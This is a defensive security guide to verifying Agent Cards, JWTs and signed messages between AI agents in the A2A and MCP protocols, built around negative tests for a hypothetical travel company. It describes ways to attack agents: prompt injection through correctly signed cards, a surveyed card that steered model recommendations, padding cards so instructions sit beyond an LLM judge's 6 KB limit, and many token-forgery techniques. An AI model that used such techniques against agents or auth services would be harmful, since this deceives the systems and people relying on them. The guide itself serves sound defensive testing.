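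Developers can easily make this mistake with the existing tools. In AG2's examples, the function that looks up a key receives the `kid` and `jku` values but not the agent's name or address, so a single lookup function for all partners cannot check whose card it is. The `kid` value does not reliably identify the agent, because two companies may both call their key "key-1". Using a separate verifier for each remote agent, loaded only with that agent's keys, is safer, and AG2's configuration allows it.

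The company cannot rely on the names in a card to tell whether the right key signed it. The sample card in the A2A Protocol specification lists the provider's website at examplegeoservices.com, but the agent's address and the address of its public keys are both under example.com. The signature does not show that the two domains belong to the same organisation. The company therefore needs its own record, agreed with each partner in advance, of which key may sign for which agent at which address.

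A tester can check that record by signing a copy of the billing agent's card with the test airline's key and serving it from the billing agent's usual location. The tester should then serve the airline's genuine card from the same location. The front-desk agent must refuse both. For the second case, Zeph has a check that compares the address in the card with the address it queried, but the operator has to turn it on.

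### Different canonical forms of the same card

An open-source verifier written in Go rejected genuine cards because it rebuilt the signed text incorrectly. According to a bug report in the project's repository, it kept fields that held only default values, including an empty `protocolVersion` and an empty `capabilities` object. A2A's Python SDK omits such fields, so the two programs produced different bytes and the signature check failed. The report proposed dropping both fields when they are empty.

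The proposed fix may create a new mismatch. Section 8.4.1 keeps required fields even when they are empty, and `capabilities` is a required field. But the step-by-step instructions in 8.4.2 and 8.4.3 tell programmers to remove properties with default values and do not repeat the exceptions. A programmer who follows only those instructions will produce a different text:

| Property in the card | Section 8.4.1 | Steps in 8.4.2 and 8.4.3, read alone |
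|---|---|---|
| `"streaming": false`, set explicitly | Keep | Remove |
| `"description": ""`, a required field | Keep | Remove |
| `"extensions": []` | Remove | Remove |

The airline's card contains the first of these properties, so its signature would fail on a client that followed the steps literally. Another problem with the example in 8.4.1 is that it keeps an empty `skills` list, although another section of the specification requires at least one entry in every required list. Red Hat also describes the canonical form in Kagenti as removing empty fields, and mentions no exceptions.

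Errors like these usually block a genuine card rather than admit a forged one. The danger is that operators who see real partners fail the check will switch it off. Zeph's documentation warns that its `require` policy may reject valid cards, because its developers have not yet checked their canonical form against a card signed with A2A's SDK.

Unknown fields can cause a more serious fault. Under the specification, clients are to ignore fields they do not recognise. If a client drops such a field before checking the signature but then gives the original card to its model, the model receives unsigned text. To test for this, the tester can add an unknown field containing a canary phrase to a signed card. The client may reject the card or discard the field, but the phrase must not reach the model.

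To find mismatches, the tester should sign cards with every SDK that the company's partners use and verify them with each of the company's clients. The cards should include a value of `false`, an empty description, an empty list and a name with accented letters. The tester should change one thing at a time, because the logs may be little help in finding the cause of a failure. AG2, for example, gives the same message for an altered card, the wrong key and a forbidden algorithm.

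### False statements in correctly signed cards

A signature links a text to a key but doesn't show whether the text is true. An owner can sign a card that exaggerates the agent's accuracy, omits something the agent does, or contains instructions for the model that reads it.

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's card leaves out some of its functions. They added an agent with hidden functions to a demonstration system built from A2A's official samples, and then ran ordinary tasks. The system never detected the hidden functions, and its score on travel tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682. In another experiment, they asked five models to pick out a genuine card mixed with ten altered copies. On average the models failed in about 82% of trials, while random guessing would fail in 91%. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but no model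 can tell from the text alone which of two plausible addresses is an airline's real one.

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million domains on the open internet for the cards that agents publish. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. They counted only cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires, which excludes cards in older formats. The total also excludes agents on private networks.

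Two people independently labelled all 310 cards. They agreed on 300 and settled the other ten by discussion. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. These labels describe only the text of the cards, since nobody checked how the agents behaved. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent to models that choose between agents, and was not an attempt to steal data. It said that "Einstein should be the top recommendation". The paper does not report how many of the 310 cards had a signature.

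The same paper introduces SecCard, a program that screens cards before an agent acts on them. It first checks that the required fields are present, then uses fixed rules to add points for features such as invisible characters, private network addresses and unsupported claims of accuracy. A score of 3 to 7 marks the card as suspicious, and 8 or more marks it as malicious. A separate language model, called the judge, also reads the card. The judge has no tools or memory, so a card that fools it can cause a wrong verdict but cannot make it do anything else.

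To test the judges, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took 60 benign cards from their survey and made ten altered versions of each, one for each type of attack in their list. GPT-5.5, the best judge, caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged 1 of the 60 originals (1.7%). They also had a model write 260 malicious or suspicious cards from scratch. The nine judges each caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of these.

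| Judge | Altered real cards caught | Synthetic cards caught | False positives, 60 originals | False positives, all 282 benign cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 92.3% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 86.5% | 6.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 5.0% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 81.9% | 15.0% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.3% | 73.8% | 15.0% | 17.0% |
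| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 70.8% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 64.2% | 63.5% | 26.7% | 44.0% |
| Phi-4 | 56.8% | 42.7% | 26.7% | 46.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 25.8% | 5.0% | 14.9% |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. The 60 originals were a random sample of the 282 benign cards, yet Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 5.0% of the sample and 25.9% of the full set. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the paper gives no other explanation. Even GPT-5.5 raised 14 false alarms on the full set while catching 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards. A company should measure a judge's false alarms on its own partners' cards before letting the judge block anything.

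SecCard also truncates the text it gives the judge to 6 kilobytes. More than 95% of the surveyed cards fit within that limit, but an attacker could pad a card and put an instruction beyond that point. A tester can put a harmless marked instruction there to see whether the fixed rules catch it. The study measured whether the judges recognised bad cards, but not whether those cards would have misled a working agent.

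### Linking a card to a running program

Inside one company, the platform that runs the agents can supply the link between a key and an agent. Red Hat describes how Kagenti does this with SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE, the software that issues them. Kagenti works on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. An identity names the organisation's trust domain, a section of the system called a namespace, and the service account under which the program runs. The billing agent's identity might be:

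```
spiffe://travel.example/ns/payments/sa/billing-agent
```

At deployment, a helper program obtains a certificate for this identity from SPIRE and signs the agent's card with the matching private key. It puts the certificate and its chain of issuing certificates in the signature's header. Kagenti checks that the chain leads to an authority it trusts, then compares the identity in the certificate with the one expected for that card. A lookalike agent under another service account cannot obtain the billing agent's certificate, so it cannot sign an altered card in the billing agent's name.

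In this design the card again includes its own key, now inside a certificate. A verifier that used the key without checking the certificate chain would have the same fault as one that trusts any `jku` address. The tester should therefore sign the billing agent's card with a home-made certificate with the right identity, and then with the front-desk agent's genuine certificate. Kagenti's strict mode must mark the card as untrusted both times. The tester should also check what happens when a certificate expires while its agent is still running.

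Red Hat acknowledges that an attacker who alters a card during the automated software build can still get a genuine agent to sign it. Its developers are exploring a second signature, made at build time, to address this. Two programs that share a service account also share an identity, so the check cannot tell them apart. The identity also stays the same if prompt injection takes over the billing agent's model.

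The method is still under development and is not part of a supported Red Hat product. It also requires control of the platform, and the travel company does not control the airline's systems, so it still needs its own record of keys for the airline's agent.

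## Verifying signatures on tokens and messages

A verified card gives the front-desk agent the billing agent's real address. When the front-desk agent presents its access token there, the billing agent must check that the login service issued it. Forged tokens usually get through because a program checks the signature with the wrong key, lets the forger choose the algorithm, or skips the check. Several libraries had such faults in 2026, and an attacker could exploit any of them without breaking a signing algorithm.

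The Internet Engineering Task Force's current advice on JWTs is RFC 8725, published in February 2020. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) is a proposed successor that covers attacks discovered since then. The version of 21 August is still a draft, so a supplier that fully follows RFC 8725 may lack the newer checks.

### The order of the checks

Before any token arrives, the billing agent's operator records what the agent will accept:

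```
issuer        travel-company-login
algorithm     ES256
keys          key-1, from the login service's published list
token type    at+jwt
audience      billing-agent
```

The agent then handles each token in this order:

1. It rejects anything other than three strings of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, joined by dots.
2. It reads the issuer's name in the token and looks it up in the operator's record. It rejects an unknown issuer.
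3. It compares the algorithm in the token's header with the one on record for that issuer, and rejects any difference.
4. It uses the header's `kid` to pick one of that issuer's recorded keys. If none matches, it rejects the token.
5. It verifies the signature over the exact header and payload it received, using the recorded key and algorithm.
6. It confirms that the verified issuer is the one whose key it used, then checks the subject, expiry, token type and audience.
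7. It acts on the claims that the verification function returned.

In step 2 the agent reads a name that nobody has verified yet. This is safe because the name can only select an existing entry in the operator's record.

Step 7 guards against a fault that Sheffer and colleagues call format confusion. Signed data can be a dot-separated string or a JSON object, and some libraries accept both. If a program verifies the JSON object but then extracts the claims by splitting the text at its dots, a forger can make it verify one payload and act on another. The character check in step 1 also blocks this attack, because it rejects the braces and quotation marks that a JSON object needs.

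### Skipped checks and the "none" algorithm

Many libraries have one function that decodes a token and another that verifies it, and a developer may call only the first. The records agent's code may also only decode tokens, because a gateway verifies them first. If so, a caller that bypasses the gateway can forge the claims in its token.

The JWT format also allows a token's header to set the algorithm to `none`, which is meant for tokens protected by other means. A forger can write any claims, choose `none` and leave the signature empty. GitHub's *jose-swift has JWT Signature Verification Bypass via None Algorithm* (2026) describes a Swift library whose verification functions accepted such tokens as valid.

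Rejecting the word `none` is a poor defence. Sheffer and colleagues describe programs that rejected `none` but ignored case when they later interpreted the header, so `noNE` passed the check. They tell library developers to use a list of permitted algorithms instead, because nobody can anticipate every unsafe or misspelled value. Their draft also forbids libraries to accept `none` unless the calling program explicitly allows it.

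### Public keys used as shared secrets

ES256 and RS256 use a private key to sign tokens and a public key to check them. HS256 uses one secret both to create the value attached to a token and to check it. HS256 is a poor fit for several agents that don't fully trust one another, because every agent that can check a token can also forge one. If the secret is a memorable password, anyone who obtains a token can test guesses at the password offline.

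It is dangerous for a program to accept both designs. Suppose the billing agent holds the login service's public key and uses the token's header to decide how to apply it. A forger labels a token HS256 and computes its value with the public key as the secret. The agent follows the header, repeats the computation with the same key, and gets the same value, so the forgery succeeds without the private key.

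GitHub's *GHSA-XGMM-8J9V-C9WX* (2026) reports that PyJWT, a Python library, rejected public keys in two common file formats when a program tried to use them as secrets, but missed keys in JSON format. Version 2.13.0 fixes this. An attacker can exploit the flaw only if the developer allows both public-key and shared-secret algorithms in one call and passes the public key as raw JSON text. PyJWT's documentation advises against both practices. A company that finds an old version of PyJWT therefore has to check how its own code calls the library to know whether it is vulnerable.

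The C library LibJWT had a variant that needed no key. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44699*, versions 3.0.0 to 3.3.2 could take an RSA key with no stated algorithm and run the HS256 check with an empty secret, so anyone could compute a valid signature. The fault affected programs that chose the algorithm from the token's header. A key's description can validly omit the algorithm, and often does, so an operator could have published a correct key list and still been exposed.

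A failed key lookup can also produce an empty secret. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Gem/Jwt package* (2026), the Ruby library ruby-jwt could accept a forged HS256 token if the token named an unknown key and the lookup function returned an empty string instead of an error. Sheffer and colleagues address this whole group of faults by requiring each key to have exactly one algorithm, which the program must enforce when it uses the key.

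### Keys that the token supplies

A token's header can contain a public key. A receiver that checks the signature with this key confirms only that whoever wrote the token also signed it. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27962* (2026) describes how the Python library Authlib did this before version 1.6.9 when the calling program supplied no key, a case in which a developer might well expect an error. A forger could therefore sign a token with a new private key and put the matching public key in the header.

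The `jku` address can mislead a client that verifies Agent Cards, and it is just as risky in a token. The same is true of `x5u`, which points to a certificate. If a receiver has to fetch keys from addresses that are not on a fixed list, Sheffer and colleagues say it should check what the hostname resolves to before connecting. A forger can register an ordinary-looking name that resolves to the receiver's own machine. The tester can set up such a name in the isolated copy and watch for a connection.

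The sender controls even the `kid` value. If the billing agent pastes it into a database query, a crafted value can change the query and which key it returns. The tester can send a `kid` that contains a single quotation mark. The agent should reply with an ordinary refusal, and a database error in the logs is a finding even though the request failed.

### Malformed expiry times and the wrong kind of token

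A token with a valid signature can still be expired or meant for a different purpose. GitHub's *CVE-2026-25537* describes a fault in how the Rust library jsonwebtoken checked time limits. If a claim such as the expiry time contained text instead of a number, the library treated the claim as absent and skipped the check, unless the developer had marked that claim as required. A forger without a signing key could not exploit this directly, because changing the claim breaks the signature. The fault matters when an outsider can influence what an issuer writes into a token, or when an issuer has a bug of its own.

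An agent may also mistake one kind of token for another. The login service may sign access tokens with the same key as ID tokens, which tell a program that a person has logged in. A billing agent that checks only the signature and the issuer could accept an ID token as permission to act.

The header's `typ` field can distinguish one kind of JWT from another, but only if its value is specific. The front-desk agent's token had the type `JWT`, which Sheffer and colleagues say is not effective typing, since any JWT could use it. The OAuth standard for JWT access tokens uses `at+jwt`. The company's login service has to start issuing that type before the billing agent requires it, or the billing agent will reject every genuine token.

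### Signed tokens inside unsigned ones

One token can contain another. Sheffer and colleagues require programs that support nested tokens to validate both layers and to reject the whole token if either fails. The Java library pac4j-jwt broke this rule. It accepted an encrypted outer token around an unsigned inner one, according to *CVE-2026-29000* in the US National Vulnerability Database. Anyone can encrypt with a server's public key, so successful decryption does not show who wrote the contents. Versions 4.5.9, 5.7.9 and 6.3.3 fix the flaw.

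Microsoft's Entra ID, the service organisations use to manage their logins and permissions, had the reverse arrangement, with a signed token inside an unsigned one. Each organisation has its own separate area in Entra ID, called a tenant. In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that a token from one tenant could give access to almost any other tenant. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) explains how this worked.

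Microsoft's email service, Exchange, sometimes has to act for a user when it calls another Microsoft service. To do so it obtained an "actor token", which Entra ID signed and which lasted about 24 hours. Exchange then wrote an outer token around it, with the algorithm `none`, to name the user. Mollema obtained an actor token in a test tenant and changed the tenant named in the outer token:

```
outer token, unsigned     tenant: the target's     user: an administrator
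  inner token, signed     tenant: Mollema's own    may act for users: true
```

The Azure AD Graph API, an older interface for managing Entra ID, accepted the token, which Mollema had expected it to refuse. It returned an error that the user did not exist in the target tenant, and when Mollema supplied a real user's identifier, it returned that tenant's data. Tenant identifiers are public and user identifiers are roughly sequential. Mollema estimated that an attacker could find a valid user identifier by trial in minutes to hours. The attacker could then look up an administrator, name that person in a new outer token and take control of the tenant. Mollema tried this only on test tenants and did not test Microsoft's separate government clouds.

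The API verified a genuine signature, but that signature did not cover the user or tenant the API acted on. The sample outer token's five-minute expiry did not limit access, because anyone holding the actor token could write a new outer token at any time.

Microsoft corrected the tenant check worldwide on 17 July 2025, three days after Mollema's report. With that fix alone, the holder of an actor token could still have named any user in the same tenant. On 6 August Microsoft also stopped issuing actor tokens for this API to applications that used credentials like Mollema's, which in effect reserved the tokens for its own internal services. The flaw entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-55241 on 4 September.

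SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft told customers in its notice that they did not need to do anything. Microsoft found no abuse in its internal records. Customers could hardly check this, because neither creating the tokens nor reading data through the old API left a log in their tenant. Changes usually did leave a log, which oddly combined the administrator's user name with Exchange's display name.

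Mollema found the flaw by altering one field at a time and seeing which changes the service still accepted. A tester can do the same with any nested token at the travel company, changing the outer token's user, organisation, audience and expiry in turn.

### Negative tests for tokens

These tests add detail to the signature, issuer and expiry rows of the test matrix. Each should end with status code 401, a log entry that names the check, and no new entry in the fake payment service's ledger.

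| Fault | What the tester sends | Check that must refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding without verifying | A genuine token with `refund:status` changed to `refund:issue` and the old signature kept | Signature |
| No algorithm | A token that names `none` and has no signature, then the same token with `noNE` | Algorithm |
| Public key as secret | A token labelled HS256, made with the login service's public key as the secret | Algorithm |
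| Empty secret | A token labelled HS256, made with an empty secret and naming an unknown key | Algorithm or key lookup |
| Key from the token | A token signed with the tester's own key, with the matching public key in its header | Key lookup |
| Unsigned outer token | An unsigned token that names a refunds employee, with the front-desk agent's genuine token inside | Algorithm of the outer token |
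| Encrypted outer token | An unsigned token encrypted with the receiver's public key, if it accepts encrypted tokens | Signature of the inner token |
| Malformed expiry | A correctly signed token with its expiry written as text, then one with no expiry | Expiry |
| Wrong type | A genuine ID token from the same login service, addressed to the billing agent | Token type |

The test login service has to sign the expired token and the token of the wrong type, or they will fail the signature check before the receiver checks their expiry or type. The tester should also start with a token that has permission to order refunds and confirm that it works. Otherwise, the receiver might reject an altered token because it lacks that permission, not because of the fault being tested. The decoding test is the exception because it starts with a token that lacks the permission and forges it by adding the permission.

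A receiver that permits only ES256 will refuse the `none` and HS256 tokens at the algorithm check and never run its key-handling code, which is the desired result. If a receiver must accept HS256 from one partner and ES256 from another, the public-key test matters much more, and the tester should repeat it under each partner's name.

### Messages that pass through an intermediary

None of these checks covers the task text sent with the token. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind HTTPS, protects that text only between one machine and the next. A gateway, queue or forwarding agent decrypts the message, holds it as plain text, and opens a new TLS connection to pass it on.

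Suppose a refunds employee approves a refund of €40, and the order passes through a queue on its way to the billing agent. Someone who can write to the queue changes 40 to 400. The TLS connections to and from the queue both work correctly, so the billing agent receives the altered order over an encrypted link from a machine it recognizes.

If the refunds desk's program signs the order itself, the billing agent can detect the change however many machines handled the message. The signed text might be:

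```
{"id": "r-7f21", "from": "refunds-desk", "to": "billing-agent",
 "time": 1796464800, "expires": 1796465100,
 "action": "refund", "booking": "K4T9",
 "amount": 40, "currency": "EUR"}
```

The signature has to cover everything the billing agent will act on. If it didn't cover `to`, an intermediary could deliver the order to a different agent that understands the same format. If each part of a message has its own signature, the signed text of each part also has to include the message's ID. Otherwise an intermediary could combine parts of two genuine messages into a new one.

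A2A does not define signatures for ordinary messages, so the company and its partners have to agree on a format and on which key belongs to which sender. Once a message is signed, an intermediary cannot edit it without breaking the signature. A gateway that removes card numbers or translates a request therefore has to send its own signed version alongside the original. Signatures do not prevent an intermediary from delaying or dropping a message. And if prompt injection leads an agent to write a harmful request, the agent's program will still sign it.

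To test message signing, the tester puts a relay between the two programs in the isolated copy. The relay first forwards an order unchanged, and the receiver must accept it. The relay then changes the amount, removes the signature, or redirects the order to another agent, and the receiver must refuse each version. As with Agent Cards, a receiver that refuses an altered order may still accept one with no signature.

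### Timestamps, nonces and used identifiers

An intermediary that cannot change a signed refund order can still deliver it twice. A time limit shortens the period in which this works. The sample order expires after 300 seconds, so a copy sent a week after the original fails, but one sent ten seconds after it passes.

To catch a copy sent before the order expires, the billing agent records the ID of every order it accepts and refuses any ID it has already seen. Without an expiry time, it would have to keep these IDs forever, because deleting one would make the old order usable again. An expiry time lets it delete old IDs and keep the record small. If orders expire after 300 seconds and the agent allows for clocks that differ by up to 60 seconds, it may accept an order from 60 seconds before its stated time until 360 seconds after. It therefore has to keep each ID for at most 420 seconds, which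 at 20 orders a second means storing up to 8,400 IDs.

A nonce, a number that is valid only once, can also prevent replayed orders and doesn't require accurate clocks. The billing agent sends the refunds desk a fresh random number, the desk includes it in the signed order, and the billing agent accepts that number once. This requires an extra exchange before every order, and it works poorly with a queue because the sender and receiver may not be running at the same time.

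Most mistakes here are in the record of used IDs. A tester should send the second copy in several ways:

- At the same moment as the first, to two running instances of the billing agent. Both may look up the ID before either has stored it.
- Just after a restart, in case the record was only in memory.
- After a forged order with the same ID. If the agent stores IDs before it verifies signatures, a forger can use up an ID and block the genuine order.
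- As an honest retry, after the tester has cut off the first reply. The agent may return the earlier result, but it must not pay again.

In every case the ledger should show exactly one refund. If the refunds desk signs the same refund again under a new ID, these checks won't detect the duplicate, so the payment rules have to catch it.

Tokens can also be replayed, because a copy may remain valid after the task has ended. *How AI Agents Get Impersonated (and How to Stop It)*, by the login software vendor ZITADEL, recommends tokens that expire with the task and are tied to a private key. With Demonstrating Proof of Possession, the client signs a short proof for each request. The proof covers the request's method and address but not the task text, so it doesn't replace a signature on the message.

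### Experiments on ACP and CORAL

In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) tested two protocols to see what happens when such checks are incomplete. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) lets developers sign each part of a message with JWS but does not require it. CORAL connects agents through a central server and handles payments between them on a blockchain.

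Louck and colleagues tested ACP by writing their own simulation of a holiday-booking system and running 50 trials with invented passport and payment details. They made the simulation check signatures only in part, to imitate a configuration they regard as common. It accepted altered and replayed messages, and the attackers extracted passport identifiers. This shows what can go wrong when signature checks are optional and a developer leaves some of them off, but not that ACP fails when every part is signed and the receiver checks every signature. Louck and colleagues rate full signing and checking as strong protection against tampering.

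For CORAL they ran the official server, again with 50 trials. A client that wants to follow a session opens a lasting connection to the server's gateway, and supplies a session ID, an agent ID and a value called `privacyKey`. The gateway had two serious faults:

| Request to CORAL's server | Result in all 50 trials |
|---|---|
| Connect with a valid session ID and a wrong `privacyKey` | Accepted |
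| Connect with an invented agent ID | Accepted |
| Send an altered message by direct web request | Refused, status code 400 |
| Send a replayed message by direct web request | Refused, status code 400 |

Anyone who learned a session ID could therefore read that session's traffic. The server logged that the invented agent was not a member of the session but left the connection open. These are authentication and authorization failures at the gateway, and signing the messages would not have stopped an intruder from reading them.

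Louck and colleagues count the two refusals as a strength of CORAL, but the tests provide limited evidence for this. The server replied "Transport not found" because each message has to belong to an open connection and the test messages did not. It would presumably have refused an unaltered message sent the same way. The tests therefore show that an outsider cannot post messages to the server without an open connection, but not whether the server would detect an altered message on a valid one. The same gateway let impostors open connections. Louck and colleagues did not intercept live traffic, and they leave to future work whether an attacker could open a connection as an impostor and then send altered messages over it.

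The paper rates A2A as vulnerable in all 12 categories that apply to it, but this rating comes from earlier literature, not an experiment. The rating also predates version 1.0 of A2A, and ACP has since merged into A2A. None of the results measures the protocol the travel company uses.

### Replacing a signing algorithm

The operator, but not senders, must be able to change the list of permitted algorithms, because ES256 and RS256 rely on mathematical problems that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve. An attacker with such a computer could compute the login service's private key from its public key and sign any token, which would then pass every check.

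Official advice on verifying signatures became more urgent in the first days of December 2026, after two sets of discoveries that are easy to confuse. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two newer US standards meant to resist quantum computers. One of them, ML-DSA, is for digital signatures. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that the new attack falls far short of breaking either standard, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

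The other discoveries concern cryptography already in use and remain unpublished. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), acknowledged on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries with implications for current systems. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes them as saying that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Record reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that these discoveries are separate from Anthropic's papers. Without the details, outsiders cannot judge whether ES256 or RS256 is weaker than before, and the statements are not evidence that anyone can forge a token today.

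The NSA told operators of national security systems to list where they use public-key algorithms and digital signatures, and to make sure they can replace them, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. On 3 December the standards agency NIST said it would retire older algorithms sooner than planned, but gave no new dates. A June memo requires US federal agencies to move their most important systems to new signatures by the end of 2031. None of this binds a travel company, though its suppliers are likely to follow the same schedule.

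At the travel company, three programs check tokens from its own login service: the billing agent, the front-desk agent and the gateway in front of the records agent. Each needs to support the new algorithm and have a new key for it before the login service starts using it. Once the last old token has expired, all three have to stop accepting the old algorithm. Until they do, an attacker who could break it could still forge tokens.

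The tester can rehearse this in the isolated copy and record how long it takes. If the list of algorithms is in a program's source code or a supplier's product, the delay may last weeks. During the overlap, a token that names the new algorithm but the old key must fail verification. Afterwards, all three programs must reject a token signed in the old way.

Large signatures can also make tokens too long for some servers to accept. An ES256 signature is 64 bytes, while an ML-DSA signature is between 2,420 and 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level. The largest takes up about 6,200 characters when encoded in a token, and many web servers reject headers longer than about 8,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the cryptographers' panel recommends the highest security level each application can support. The tester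 should therefore send full-sized tokens through every gateway before the company picks a level.

The panel also encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, in case one fails. The receiver must then require both signatures, because if it accepts either one, a forger needs to break only the weaker scheme. To check this, the tester should send one token in which only the first signature is valid and another in which only the second is valid. The receiver should refuse both tokens.

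## Limiting what a token permits and where it is accepted

A token can pass every signature check and still be dangerous if the login service granted too much access. Four limits contain the damage. Scope limits what the holder may do, audience limits which services should accept the token, lifetime limits how long it works, and key binding limits who can use it.

Suppose the login service issues this token to the front-desk agent five minutes before noon, with all four limits in place:

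```
{"iss": "travel-company-login", "sub": "front-desk-agent",
 "aud": "billing-agent",
 "scope": "refund:status",
 "iat": 1796471700, "exp": 1796472000,
 "cnf": {"jkt": "(fingerprint of the front-desk agent's public key)"}}
```

The `iat` claim records when the token was issued, and `cnf` ties the token to a key. Loosening any one of the four limits makes the token dangerous.

### One loose limit at a time

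If the login service adds `refund:issue` to the scope, a stranger's message can lead the front-desk agent's model to order a refund. The order goes to the right service, within five minutes, from the agent that holds the key, so the other limits don't stop it.

A loose audience does the most harm when scope names are generic. Suppose the company uses the permission names `read` and `write` at every agent. `read` covers refund statuses at the billing agent and passport notes at the records agent, so a token with the scope `read` and both agents in `aud` gives access to the notes. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig explain in *RFC 8707*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), that a request for several scopes at several services asks for every scope at every service. The front-desk agent needs to read refund statuses and write new passport notes. If a developer requests one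 token for both jobs, the token also lets the agent order refunds and read passport notes.

A token's lifetime matters even if nobody steals the token. Suppose a refunds employee's program gets a token with `refund:issue` at nine in the morning, and at ten a manager moves the employee to another department. If the token lasts 24 hours and the billing agent checks it only against the login service's public key, the employee can order refunds until nine the next day. FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization* warns that a stolen token also keeps working after a logout or a password change. A receiver can avoid this by checking the token with the login service on every call, which OAuth calls introspection, but this adds a request to each call.

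Without `cnf`, the token is an ordinary bearer token. A thief who copies a refunds employee's token can use it on another machine to order refunds until it expires.

*RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession, in which the receiver checks that the key behind the client's signed proof matches the fingerprint in the token's `cnf` field, and that the proof contains a hash of the token. A service that supports both key-bound and ordinary bearer tokens must reject a key-bound token presented as a bearer token. But a service that predates key binding will probably ignore `cnf` and accept the token from anyone, so issuing key-bound tokens may not protect the company until its services check the binding. IETF's *EPOP*, a draft from July 2026, proposes a form of key binding that would also work over connections other than HTTP.

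Fett and colleagues consider audience limits too cumbersome for many deployments, and prefer key binding as a defence against a service that reuses the tokens it receives. For agents, key binding is a poor substitute for audience limits because, in the `read` and `write` example, the danger comes from the front-desk agent itself, which has the key.

### How MCP ties a token to one server

The login service can set a narrow audience only if it knows where the client intends to use the token. In its July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol requires the client to state this twice. When the billing agent first calls the currency tool on behalf of an employee, the full exchange is as follows:

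1. The tool refuses the call with status code 401. The reply points to a metadata document and should name the scope that the call needs, such as `rates:read`.
2. The billing agent's client reads the document to find the supplier's authorization server, then reads that server's own metadata to find its login and token addresses.
3. The client identifies itself to the authorization server. Its ID can be a web address where the server finds a description of the client, so the two need no earlier contact.
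4. The client records the authorization server's name and generates a random secret. It then opens the login page in a browser, and includes a hash of the secret, the scope, and a `resource` parameter with the currency tool's address.
5. The employee consents. The authorization server returns a one-time code and should add its own name, which the client compares with the name it recorded.
6. The client exchanges the code for a token, and sends the secret and the `resource` parameter with it. Someone who intercepted only the code cannot do this.
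7. The client repeats its call with the token. The tool must check that the issuer made the token for this tool, and return 401 if not.

The name check in step 5 counters a mix-up attack, in which an attacker runs one of the authorization servers that a client uses and tries to obtain a code issued by an honest one. The secret doesn't prevent this attack, because the client would send it to the attacker along with the code. The name check works only if the honest server includes its name in the reply, which MCP recommends but does not yet require. A tester can set up one authorization server that returns the wrong name and another that advertises that it includes its name but omits it. The client must discard both replies without sending the code anywhere.

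Step 6 has a gap. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that `resource` ties a token to its audience only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". Clients have to send the parameter even when the server doesn't support it, and they can't tell from the reply whether the server acted on it.

*OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2025) describes an attack that uses this gap. An attacker sets up a service and lists an honest login service as its authorization server. The client requests a token for the attacker's service, but the login service ignores `resource` and issues a token based on scope alone. The client then sends the token to the attacker, who uses it at a real service that trusts the same login service. The real service's audience check will not stop this if the login service fills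 in a default audience that matches.

McGuinness and Hanson propose that the authorization server name the accepted resource in its reply, but their proposal was still a working draft when it was revised in March (McGuinness, Hanson and Skokan, 2026). Until clients can rely on something like it, a tester should ask the company's authorization server for a token with `resource` set to an invented address. The server should refuse. If it issues a token, the tester should try that token at each of the company's agents.

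The address in `resource` can also be too general. If the currency supplier serves many customers from one machine, Campbell and colleagues advise including the part of the address that identifies the customer. Otherwise one customer's token may work in another customer's area.

Dissanayaka says the most common exploit of MCP in production is audience confusion, where a service accepts a token issued for a different service. The article gives no figures to support this.

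### How MCP's authorization rules developed

The July 2026 revision is MCP's fifth release, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Most of the rules on tokens are older, and a server's age gives a tester a good idea of which ones its developers may have missed:

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | OAuth rules, but no `resource` parameter and no separate rule on audience |
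| June 2025 | Clients must send `resource`; MCP servers count as resource servers, separate from the service that issues tokens |
| November 2025 | Clients can request more scopes as they need them; a client can use a web address as its ID |
| July 2026 | Clients must check the authorization server's name if the reply includes it, and must not reuse stored client credentials at another authorization server |

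The March 2025 text of Model Context Protocol (2025) included an example in which the MCP server issued its own tokens. A server that accepts only its own tokens has little need for an audience check. The check becomes essential once several servers share a login service, which the June revision made easier. According to the June list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025), `resource` is required to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens.

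*The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* notes that servers have had to reject tokens with the wrong audience since the June 2025 revision of the MCP specification. A supplier that added its audience check only with the July 2026 revision was more than a year late.

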